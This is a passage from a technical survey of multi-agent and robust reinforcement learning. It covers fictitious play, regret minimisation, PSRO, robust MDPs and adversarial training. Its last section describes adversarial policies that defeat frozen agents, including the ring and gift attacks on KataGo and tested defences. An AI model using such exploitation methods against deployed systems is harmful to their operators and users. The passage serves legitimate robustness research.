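Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors start with rock and keep their current move when another would do equally well against the opponent's past moves. They play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on, with each later run 3 rounds longer than the one before. After 46 rounds, each has played rock 10 times, paper 15 times and scissors 21 times. An opponent could win an average of 0.13 a round against those frequencies, and 0.023 a round against the frequencies after 1,306 rounds. The average policy converges, but the current policy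 never does, because each player is always repeating a single move, which has an exploitability of 1.

In this example, exploitability falls roughly like 1/√t after t rounds, and Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always converges at least that fast. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved this with a 10-by-10 game in which exploitability falls only like t^(−1/3), even though no ties occur after the first round. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) gives a game for every whole number k ≥ 2 in which exploitability falls like t^(−1/k). The game for k = 8 has 76 actions per player, and halving exploitability there takes about 256 times as many rounds.

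The frequencies may also never settle on one equilibrium. Consider this game, with payoffs to the row player:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

Any mix that plays row 1 with probability between 1/4 and 3/4 guarantees the game's value of 1/4. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that if a player's optimal strategies form a region like this one, all of them use every action, and the player starts without a prior belief, then that player's frequencies keep moving forever. This does little harm in practice, since every strategy in the region is optimal. Outside zero-sum games, the frequencies may not even approach an equilibrium, as Shapley showed with an example in 1963.

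### Regret minimisation

Regret is the difference between what a player earned and what the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned. It gives a simple route to equilibrium in zero-sum games. Let R₁ and R₂ be the two players' regrets after T rounds, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the strategies they played. The row player's regret is the most it could have earned against ȳ over T rounds, minus what it did earn. The column player's regret is what it did concede, minus the least it could have conceded against x̄. When we add them, the actual payoffs cancel:

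R₁ + R₂ = T × [max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y)]

The bracketed term is the duality gap, which equals the sum of the exploitabilities of the two average strategies. If both regrets grow more slowly than T, the gap shrinks to zero as T grows.

Multiplicative weights is a standard algorithm with this property. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(η × the total payoff the action would have earned so far). If η is very large, this is nearly fictitious play. With a suitably small η, regret grows no faster than √T whatever the opponent does, so the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. An "optimistic" version counts the latest round twice, as a forecast of the next one, and improves the rate to 1/T when both players use it and see the payoffs of all their actions. Poker programs use a related algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation, which runs one regret-minimising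 learner at each information set.

The guarantee again covers only the averages. Cai and colleagues emphasise that the strategies the players actually use can cycle or behave chaotically, even in simple zero-sum games.

### Double oracle and PSRO

Best-response training goes in circles because it discards old policies. Double oracle, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum proposed in 2003, keeps them:

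1. Give each player a small set of policies.
2. Fill in a payoff matrix for every pairing of the two sets. This matrix is the meta-game, in which choosing a policy counts as a single action.
3. Find an equilibrium of the meta-game, which gives a mix over each player's set.
4. Compute each player's best response to the other's mix, from among all policies in the full game.
5. If neither best response earns more than the equilibrium payoff, stop. Otherwise add the best responses to the sets and return to step 2.

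In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players' policy sets start with only rock. The best response is paper, so the loop adds it to both sets. In the meta-game with rock and paper, both players choose paper, so the loop adds scissors next. The third meta-game is the full game. At its equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time, and the loop stops. The loop adds policies in the same order as they appear in the cycle, but the meta-game combines them. Exploitability stays at 1 until the last addition, which shows that adding a policy may not reduce it. In the worst case, the loop has to add every deterministic policy, and a large game has far too many for that to be practical.

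Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the deep learning version of this procedure. It uses reinforcement learning to approximate the best response in step 4 and estimates the payoffs in step 2 from simulated matches. The rule for mixing old policies can also vary. Putting all the weight on the newest policy reproduces the rock-paper-scissors cycle, weighting all policies equally gives a form of fictitious play, and taking the weights from an equilibrium of the meta-game gives double oracle.

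PSRO takes a lot of computation, since each round trains new networks and k policies per side require k² estimated payoffs. Its stopping test is also less conclusive than it would be with exact best responses. The mix is an equilibrium if the exact best response gains nothing, but a trained network may gain nothing because training failed to find a good response.

### Nash-Q and general-sum games

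Junling Hu and Michael Wellman extended minimax-Q to general-sum games in an algorithm called Nash-Q. Each agent keeps a Q-table for every agent, itself included, and so must observe everyone's actions and rewards. At the next state s′, it treats the tables as a one-shot game, finds a Nash equilibrium, and uses agent i's payoff in that equilibrium where Q-learning would use a maximum:

Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) + α [rᵢ + γ Nashᵢ(s′)]

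This rule doesn't specify which equilibrium the agents should use. At the crossing, each driver might value the state at 7, its payoff in the equilibrium it prefers, and then both would go.

The convergence proof avoids the problem by imposing a strong condition on the one-shot games that arise during learning. Either every game has a joint action that gives all the agents their highest possible payoffs at once, or every game has an equilibrium in which no agent is worse off if the others deviate. The first case is close to pure cooperation and the second is close to a zero-sum game. The crossing meets neither requirement. No outcome gives both drivers 7, and in all three equilibria at least one driver is worse off if the other switches to going. Checking the true game isn't enough, because the condition must also hold at every step for the estimated tables, which change during training.

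Better algorithms can't remove the difficulty entirely. Finding a Nash equilibrium in even one state is PPAD-complete in the worst case, and Garrido-Merchán points to impossibility theorems for learning rules in which no player uses the others' payoffs. In his retrospective, Littman doubts that the general-sum problem "can be meaningfully solved". Researchers who want guarantees for general-sum games therefore often aim for coarse correlated equilibria instead.

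### How much experience is enough?

Theorists now know quite precisely how much data is needed to learn zero-sum Markov games with a fixed length of H steps, S states, and A and B actions for the two players. Learning is easiest when the learner has a simulator that can try any pair of actions in any state. The direct method samples every combination of state and actions equally often, estimates the transition probabilities and solves the estimated game. Chen and colleagues show that this method needs on the order of H⁴SAB/ε² samples to find policies from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching to another policy.

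Q-FTRL, an algorithm from *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022), needs only about H⁴S(A + B)/ε² samples. With 100 actions per player, this replaces a factor of 10,000 with 200. Q-FTRL needs fewer samples because it chooses them adaptively. Each player estimates how its own actions do against the opponent's current play, so it doesn't need an estimate for every pair of actions. Any method needs at least a constant multiple of H⁴S max(A, B)/ε² samples, so Q-FTRL is optimal for two players up to logarithmic factors. With more players, the number of samples the direct method needs grows with the product of their numbers of actions, while the number Q-FTRL needs to find a coarse correlated equilibrium grows with the sum. Chen and colleagues conjecture that it only has to grow with the largest number of actions any one player has.

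Without a simulator, players see only the states that their own play reaches. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) compare algorithms for this harder case in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning*. V-learning needs about H⁶S(A + B)/ε² samples, which scales well with the players' numbers of actions, A and B, but poorly with the length of the game, H. Its output policy also depends on more than the current state and time step. Their own algorithm needs about H⁴SAB/ε² samples and returns a Markov policy, which depends only on the current state and time step, but this bound applies only after at least SABH¹⁰ samples. None of the algorithms they compare achieves both the H⁴ and the A + B scaling.

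These results assume finitely many states. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) obtains the same 1/ε² dependence on accuracy for zero-sum games with continuous states, finitely many actions and no fixed end. This appears to be the first such result without extra assumptions about the game's structure.

### Convergence of the policies actually played

Many of these guarantees apply to an average or mixture of past policies. Tables of probabilities are easy to average, but Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that nobody has a clear way to average policies stored as neural networks. Theorists have therefore studied last-iterate convergence, in which the current policies themselves approach equilibrium.

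In matrix games where players see the payoffs of all their actions, Cai and colleagues found a way to make the players' current policies converge to equilibrium. Each player privately runs an ordinary regret-minimising algorithm but plays the running average of that algorithm's strategies. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, a player can multiply the payoffs it sees by the round number, subtract the previous round's product, and recover what its private algorithm would have observed. The current policies are therefore the averages of the original process, and they converge at the same 1/T rate.

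Convergence is slower when each player sees only the payoff of its own action and not what the opponent did. In the two-by-two game, if the column player uses its optimal mix, both rows pay 0.2 on average, so the row player can't tell from its payoffs which mix to use. It can learn only while the column player plays suboptimally, but last-iterate convergence requires the column player to settle on its optimal mix.

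Fiegel and colleagues turned this into a lower bound. Suppose the row player must distinguish two games whose payoffs differ by ε, while the column player is δ away from its optimal mix. Each round then provides about (δε)² of evidence. If both δ and ε shrink like t^(−a), the total evidence after t rounds is about t × t^(−4a), which goes to zero if a is greater than 1/4. The error of the current policies therefore can't reliably shrink faster than t^(−1/4), whereas the error of the averaged policies can shrink like t^(−1/2). Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) attain the t^(−1/4) rate with high probability, up to logarithmic factors, in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*.

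*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) extends the t^(−1/4) rate to games with many states. The best earlier rate of this kind, from *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023), was slightly slower than t^(−1/9). Halving the error now takes about 16 times as many rounds, compared with more than 500 times as many at the earlier rate.

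Learning is harder with many states because each state's matrix game depends on the estimated values of later states, so the game changes as those estimates change. Zhang's algorithm holds the value estimates fixed until play has visited every state, then changes each by a small, capped amount. If the estimates are still far from what the players observe, it also slows the rate at which it relaxes its regularisation, the penalty that keeps action probabilities away from zero.

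The theorem assumes that, whatever policies the two players use, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most some number L. The corridor violates this assumption because an agent that always steps left never reaches R. Most board games violate it too, because players can avoid whole families of positions. The bound also has large constants, including a factor of (1 − γ)^(−9/4), which is about 32,000 when γ = 0.99. Since the bound shrinks at a rate of t^(−1/4), it takes about 10¹⁸ rounds to cancel that factor. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee useful accuracy in a realistic time.

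### What self-play achieves

Self-play has worked far better in practice than these bounds suggest, producing programs that beat the best human players at Go and poker. A learner that plays itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, and it needs no human examples. In Go, the players also take turns and see the whole board, so an optimal policy doesn't have to randomise.

None of this bounds exploitability. In a symmetric game, any policy breaks even against a copy of itself, however good or bad it is. A rising win rate against earlier versions doesn't prove progress either. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, every policy beats its predecessor completely, but none is less exploitable than the first. Littman's self-trained Q-learner beat two outside opponents before it lost every completed game to its challenger.

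Training against a varied population of opponents helps. DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in 2019, trained against a league of past agents and against "exploiters" trained only to beat the current ones. But an exploiter finds only the weaknesses that its own training uncovers. The same limit applies when researchers freeze a finished policy and train a challenger against it, as Littman did. The policy is at least as exploitable as the challenger's winnings indicate, but a challenger that wins nothing may just have learned poorly. Superhuman Go programs have lost to challengers trained against frozen copies of them.

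## Does training against an invented opponent make a single agent more robust?

A designer may train a robot against an opponent even when its task, such as walking across a room, doesn't involve one. Engineers usually train robots in simulators because practice on a real machine is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. No simulator gets the robot's weight or the floor's friction exactly right, so a policy that works in simulation can fail on the real machine. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues proposed treating such errors as forces. Extra friction, for example, acts like a push against the direction of motion. They added a second agent to the simulator and trained it to push the robot in whatever way did the most harm.

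Control engineers had already used a similar idea. In H-infinity control, which emerged in the 1980s, they look for the controller least sensitive to the worst possible disturbance. The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this is a minimax game between the controller and the disturbance.

### The objective and the algorithm

The robot and its opponent play a zero-sum Markov game. At each step, the robot chooses an action a, the opponent chooses a force b, and the opponent loses whatever reward r the robot gains. If R(μ, ν) is the robot's expected return when it uses policy μ and the opponent uses policy ν, the robot's aim is

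max over μ of min over ν of R(μ, ν)

Training starts with random policies and alternates between the two agents:

1. Hold ν fixed. Simulate a batch of episodes, use the robot's rewards to improve μ, and repeat a set number of times.
2. Hold μ fixed. Simulate new batches and use the opponent's rewards to improve ν in the same way.
3. Return to step 1.

Each phase is an ordinary one-agent problem, but the alternation can go round in circles, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

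The robot's rewards are accurate throughout training. If a push knocks it over, it earns little because it really has fallen. A policy that earns a high return has therefore done the task despite the pushes.

### The original results

Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. Depending on the task, the opponent could push a pole balanced on a cart, the centre of a swimmer, the foot of a one-legged hopper, both feet of a walker, or the feet and torso of a two-legged "cheetah". They trained 50 policies per task from different random starts, both with and without an opponent. The table gives the average return of the best policy of each kind when tested without an opponent.

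| Task | Trained alone | Trained with an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1000 | 1000 |
| Cheetah | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker | 5418 | 5854 |

Training with an opponent raised the best score by 7% and 8% on two tasks and lowered it by about 1% on two others. The average score over all 50 policies was higher on all four harder tasks.

After training, the researchers changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction. The policies trained alone lost much of their return when the friction changed, while those trained with an opponent lost less. The opponent-trained policies also did better across a range of masses, and those for the cheetah and the hopper did better under most combinations of new mass and friction. The opponent had never altered either quantity, so practice against pushes helped with a different kind of change. However,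 these policies were compared only with ones trained in a single, unvarying simulator, which is a weak baseline.

### Robust MDPs

The theory of robust MDPs partly explains why pushes can prepare a robot for a change of mass. In a robust MDP, the designer specifies a set 𝒫 of possible transition models, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

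Here R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under model P, and an imaginary adversary called nature picks P. According to Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), J. K. Satia and R. E. Lave noticed the resemblance to Shapley's games in the first paper on the subject, in 1973.

For an arbitrary set of models, even calculating the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Theorists therefore usually assume that the set is rectangular, which means that the transition probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in other states.

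This assumption can make the worst case worse than anything that could really happen. Suppose a delivery robot must climb a ramp and then cross a windy bridge, and earns a reward of 1 if it does both. A light robot succeeds with probability 0.9 on the ramp and 0.5 on the bridge, while a heavy robot succeeds with probability 0.5 on the ramp and 0.9 on the bridge. Either robot therefore completes the trip with probability 0.45. But a rectangular set that contains both models must also contain one in which the robot is heavy on the ramp and light on the bridge, where the probability is only 0.25.

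In return, rectangularity makes it possible to solve the problem one state at a time, by repeatedly applying a version of Shapley's operator in which nature's choice of transition model replaces the opponent's action:

(Tv)(s) = max over π(s) of min over P(s) of Σ π(s, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

Here v is the current guess at the states' values, and the sums run over actions a and next states s′. Rectangularity ensures that nature's worst choices in each state combine into a model in the set.

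A game against an opponent can be rewritten as a robust MDP, provided the reward depends only on the states and the agent's own action. If the opponent plays b with probability ν(b | s), the agent faces the averaged model

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ ν(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

The opponent can choose its probabilities separately in each state, so the set of all such models is rectangular. Because the opponent can randomise, the set is also convex, meaning it contains every average of its members.

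Going from a robust MDP to a game takes more care, because nature chooses a model once, while an opponent can act differently at every step. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and each round trip takes two steps. Nature decides once which door leads to the reward. With γ = 0.9, an agent that tosses a coin each time has an expected return of 2.37, but one that tosses a coin the first time and remembers the result has an expected return of 4.29. If an opponent could secretly swap the doors before each choice, memory would be useless and the agent could guarantee an expected return of only 2.37.

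The difference arises because this set contains only two models, so it isn't convex. If nature may choose any probabilities in between, it can make each door good half the time, and memory no longer helps the agent. Grand-Clément proves a general version for problems with finitely many states and actions and a discounted return. If the set is rectangular, convex and compact (closed and bounded), some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, and it doesn't matter whether the agent or nature commits first. The robust MDP and the game then have the same solution. The result doesn't automatically extend to long-run average rewards, because optimal play in the game may then depend on the players' past moves.

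Some sets meet a stronger condition, under which nature can choose separately for each action as well as each state. The corresponding game is turn-based, and nature sees the agent's action before choosing. The agent then gains nothing by randomising, and the set doesn't need to be convex. Under the weaker condition, nature must choose without seeing the action, and the agent's best policy may be random.

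A robot's mass is the same in every state, so the set of models for different masses isn't rectangular. But suppose that in every state the opponent can push the robot in a way that has the same effect as a particular change in mass. The opponent can then imitate that change, so a policy's worst-case return against the opponent is a lower bound on the policy's return at the new mass. The bound may be much too low, because the opponent can also imitate a robot whose mass changes as it walks. The bound is also only guaranteed if the return is measured against the strongest possible opponent, and training a neural network may find a weaker one.

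### Interfering with the controls

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) let the opponent interfere with the agent's actions. In the probabilistic version, the opponent's action b replaces the agent's action a with probability α, like an occasional shove. In the noisy version, the agent carries out the blend (1 − α)a + αb, like a constant drag. In the three-cell corridor with no one at the door, a probabilistic opponent with α = 0.1 does best by always stepping left, which lowers the value of M from 0.976 to 0.950.

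The probabilistic version is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set. The agent doesn't need to randomise, because its choice has no effect on the steps the opponent takes over. In the noisy version, the agent's and opponent's actions combine, so the best policy may be random. Both versions let the designer choose a single number, α, instead of a set of models, but they cover only the disturbances that interference with the agent's actions can produce.

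Tessler and colleagues tested both versions on simulated robots with masses not used in training. In most tasks, both beat a standard algorithm, even without any disturbance. The probabilistic version did worse than the standard algorithm at balancing a pole. Tessler and colleagues had tuned α on the hopper, and suggest that this value may have made the opponent too strong for the pole task.

### Known failures and proposed remedies

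If an opponent can knock the robot over whatever it does, every policy earns about the same reward and the robot learns nothing. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this in a simulated walker, which spent much of its training near the ground and barely moving. The simplest remedy is to cap the opponent's force. Other methods make the opponent stronger over time. CAT (2022) raises its strength on a fixed schedule, and QARL (2024) starts with a partly random opponent and gradually makes it more rational.

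An opponent can also be too weak. If it applies no force, the robot's training is just ordinary training. If its policy never changes, the robot may learn to counter only that policy. Pinto and colleagues therefore keep training the opponent, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) trains the robot against several opponents instead of one.

Training may be unstable even with an opponent of suitable strength. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found training to be unstable in linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the simplest problems in control. Proposed remedies include the extragradient method and MixedNE-LD, which adds random noise to the updates to help the agents escape poor local solutions.

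Worst-case training can also produce overly cautious policies, because it prepares for the worst model however unlikely that model is. One remedy is to use what is known about how likely different models are, as in a distributionally robust MDP. There, nature chooses a probability distribution over models from a limited set, and the environment draws a new model from it at every step. Grand-Clément shows that, if nature can choose the distribution for each state independently, only the average model matters, so the problem becomes a robust MDP whose set contains only these averages. Another remedy is to build every state's transition probabilities from a few shared components and let nature vary only the components, so that the probabilities in related states change together.

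The robot practises only against disturbances its opponent can produce, and this limit is the hardest to remove. For example, an opponent that pushes on the robot's feet gives it no practice with a faulty sensor. Pinto and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the task to choose what the opponent can do, which could include suddenly changing mass or friction, but this helps only with disturbances the designer has thought of.

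### An opponent that eases off

RACER, which Wu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, changes the opponent's reward from −r to −(r + D(s)), where D(s) measures how much danger the robot is in. For the walker, D(s) grows as the torso drops below a set height or the speed exceeds a limit. The opponent therefore loses reward for keeping the robot close to falling. The game is no longer exactly zero-sum, but the robot still receives its true reward.

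RACER's second change concerns how the agents estimate Q-values. The underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains two networks (critics) to estimate each Q-value and uses the lower estimate, because a single network tends to guess too high. Pushes can make the two estimates, q₀ and q₁, diverge, and the lower one may then be much too low. RACER adds a penalty proportional to the average of

(q₀ − q₁)² / [4(S + δ)]

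where S is the average size of the estimates and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty discourages large disagreements without forcing the two networks to be identical.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues froze each trained robot and trained a new opponent against it, much as Littman did with his soccer players. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over five training runs.

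| Method | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method of Pinto and colleagues | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 |
| MixedNE-LD | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 |

On a fourth task, balancing a pole, RACER, QARL and the original method all scored about 498.

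RACER has the highest average on every task, but five runs are too few to establish an advantage. Its lead of 42 on the walker has a standard error of about 31, and its leads on the hopper and cheetah are smaller than their standard errors. A separate test of the critic penalty also suggests that the scores are very noisy. Compared with no penalty, weights of 0.0001 and 0.01 raised the average score on all four tasks, while the intermediate weight of 0.001 lowered it on all four.

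The earlier remedies, CAT and MixedNE-LD, look no better. Both scored below the original method on every task, although their opponents had different powers, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Wu and colleagues also trained robots without an opponent but didn't test those robots against one, so we can't tell from their results how much any of these methods improves on ordinary training when a robot is attacked.

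### Randomising the simulator instead

Domain randomisation is a simpler way to prepare a robot for the real world. The designer draws the mass, friction and other parameters at random at the start of each episode, and the robot learns one policy for all of them. *RRLS* (2024), a collection of benchmark tasks for robust methods, notes that this maximises the average return over the simulators, not the worst-case return. Suppose one policy scores 100 on nine floors out of ten and 0 on the tenth, which is ice, while another scores 80 on all ten. Domain randomisation would select the first because its average is 90, whereas worst-case training would select the second. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) accepts averaging where designers can check that the results transfer to the real task, but not where a rare failure would be dangerous.

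Randomising can also slow training. In tests on a four-legged robot, *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) found that randomisation learned more slowly than a worst-case method trained in just one simulator. With randomisation, a single policy has to cope with simulators that may differ greatly. Active domain randomisation is a compromise between random and adversarial training. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), it learns to pick varied parameters that make the agent behave differently than in a reference simulator.

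*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* compares domain randomisation with adversarial training. Domain randomisation gave the most robust policies when its parameters were well chosen. When they were badly chosen, it did worse than adversarial training, even though the test used the same masses and frictions that the randomised policy had trained on. The policy trained with badly chosen parameters had learned to do well at low friction and did much worse on average. Domain randomisation is therefore the better choice when a designer knows which parameters will vary and can sample them sensibly. An invented opponent is more useful when the possible disturbances are too numerous to list but resemble forces that it can apply.

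## Can an opponent defeat a trained agent without touching its rewards or inputs?

An adversarial policy is an opponent's policy trained to make one particular victim fail. The opponent follows the same rules as any other player and can't alter the victim's rewards, observations or network. The victim has usually finished training, so its policy no longer changes. Littman's challengers, which won every completed game against his Q-learners, fit this description. Researchers have since found such opponents for much stronger agents, including Go programs that play far better than any human.

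### The attacker's problem

Once the victim's policy is frozen, the opponent faces an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), with transitions and rewards averaged over the victim's actions. Its environment stays the same while it learns, so it can use ordinary reinforcement learning to look for a best response and doesn't have to find an equilibrium. If the victim remembers earlier steps, the MDP's state has to include the contents of that memory.

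The opponent doesn't need to know the victim's policy, because it can treat the victim's choices as part of the environment's randomness. Suppose the victim in the earlier two-by-two game plays each row half the time. An opponent that tries both columns finds that it loses an average of 0.5 a round with column 1 and nothing with column 2. It settles on column 2, and the victim earns 0 instead of the 0.2 it could have guaranteed.

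### Robots that fall over untouched

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) attacked simulated robots that another team had trained by self-play in four games: a penalty shootout, a race in which a runner must get past a blocker, and sumo wrestling with two-legged or four-legged bodies. The attackers could watch a victim act as often as they liked but couldn't see its network's weights. They trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and rewarded it only for winning.

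In the race, an ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, and the adversary stopped it in 86%. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. In two-legged sumo, where falling means losing, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents did.

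To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from it by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical value. They changed nothing else. The table gives the percentage of races the blocker won.

| | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47 | 78 |
| Adversary | 86 | 1 |

A runner that couldn't see its opponent did worse against an ordinary blocker but was almost completely protected from the adversary. The adversary therefore won by affecting what the runner saw, even though those observations were accurate. The runner's network had learned reactions that the adversary could trigger, whereas an ideal decision-maker could ignore an unhelpful observation. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of races, so unfamiliar behavior alone doesn't explain the runner's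 falls.

The adversary did much worse in four-legged sumo than in two-legged sumo. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions it could use to influence the victim (15 instead of 24). But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't show that their explanation is correct.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its skill against ordinary blockers. One retrained against both did better, though the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. But when the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They won by tripping the runner, which suggests that retraining had fixed the original weakness but left others.

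Later work has made the search for adversaries more systematic. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) use one language model to write candidate reward functions for the adversary and another to pick the best after short training runs. In sumo, for example, the adversary earns extra reward for unbalancing the victim. Further training concentrates on states where a random action by the victim would harm the victim most. They report higher success rates than earlier methods, again without access to the victim's network.

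### A superhuman Go program

The robots played their sports worse than people do, so more skill might have removed their weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then explores possible continuations, and the number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches.

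The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights, which they call gray-box access. Anyone who can run their own copy of a program has at least this much access.

The adversary played games against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to choose the replies. An adversary that loses every game learns little, so it first faced early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more.

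The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by leaving stones in KataGo's area, which KataGo didn't remove before passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo had trained on, an area doesn't count as a player's territory while enemy stones remain in it. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

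They repeated the attack on the patched program and got an adversary that wins by capturing stones. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This adversary used 14% of KataGo's training computation. It also beat the original, unpatched KataGo:

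| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but it is not a practical defence. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

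The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. These results are the best evidence that the adversary exploits a specific weakness in KataGo and isn't just a strong player trained with less compute.

Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs. A human could adapt better than the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Other people have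 since used the strategy against several programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of its 50 games against one later network, even when that network used only 32 visits. After more training against the improved networks, however, the adversary won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

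*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own defence, after at least twice as much training on attack positions. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play.

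The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe that might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it matched top human players at 32,768 visits.

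They trained new adversaries against each defended program, with these results:

| Defence | New adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring attack, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
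| Nine rounds of training | Ring attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring attack, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops KataGo from capturing back. The other adversaries all used variants of the ring attack that differed in the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's network apparently does not learn a general concept of a ring, even from many examples in which the ring decides the game.

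The defences helped somewhat. The nine-round program reliably beat every adversary it had trained against when it used at least 16 visits, and the separately trained adversary almost stopped winning when the program searched more. But the adversaries still took much less computation to train than their victims. The "gift" adversary used 6% as much, and the two that attacked the nine-round program used 26% and less than 5%. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending a program against one fixed attack takes little computation, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. The bottleneck is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as the defensive training in their nine-round experiment.

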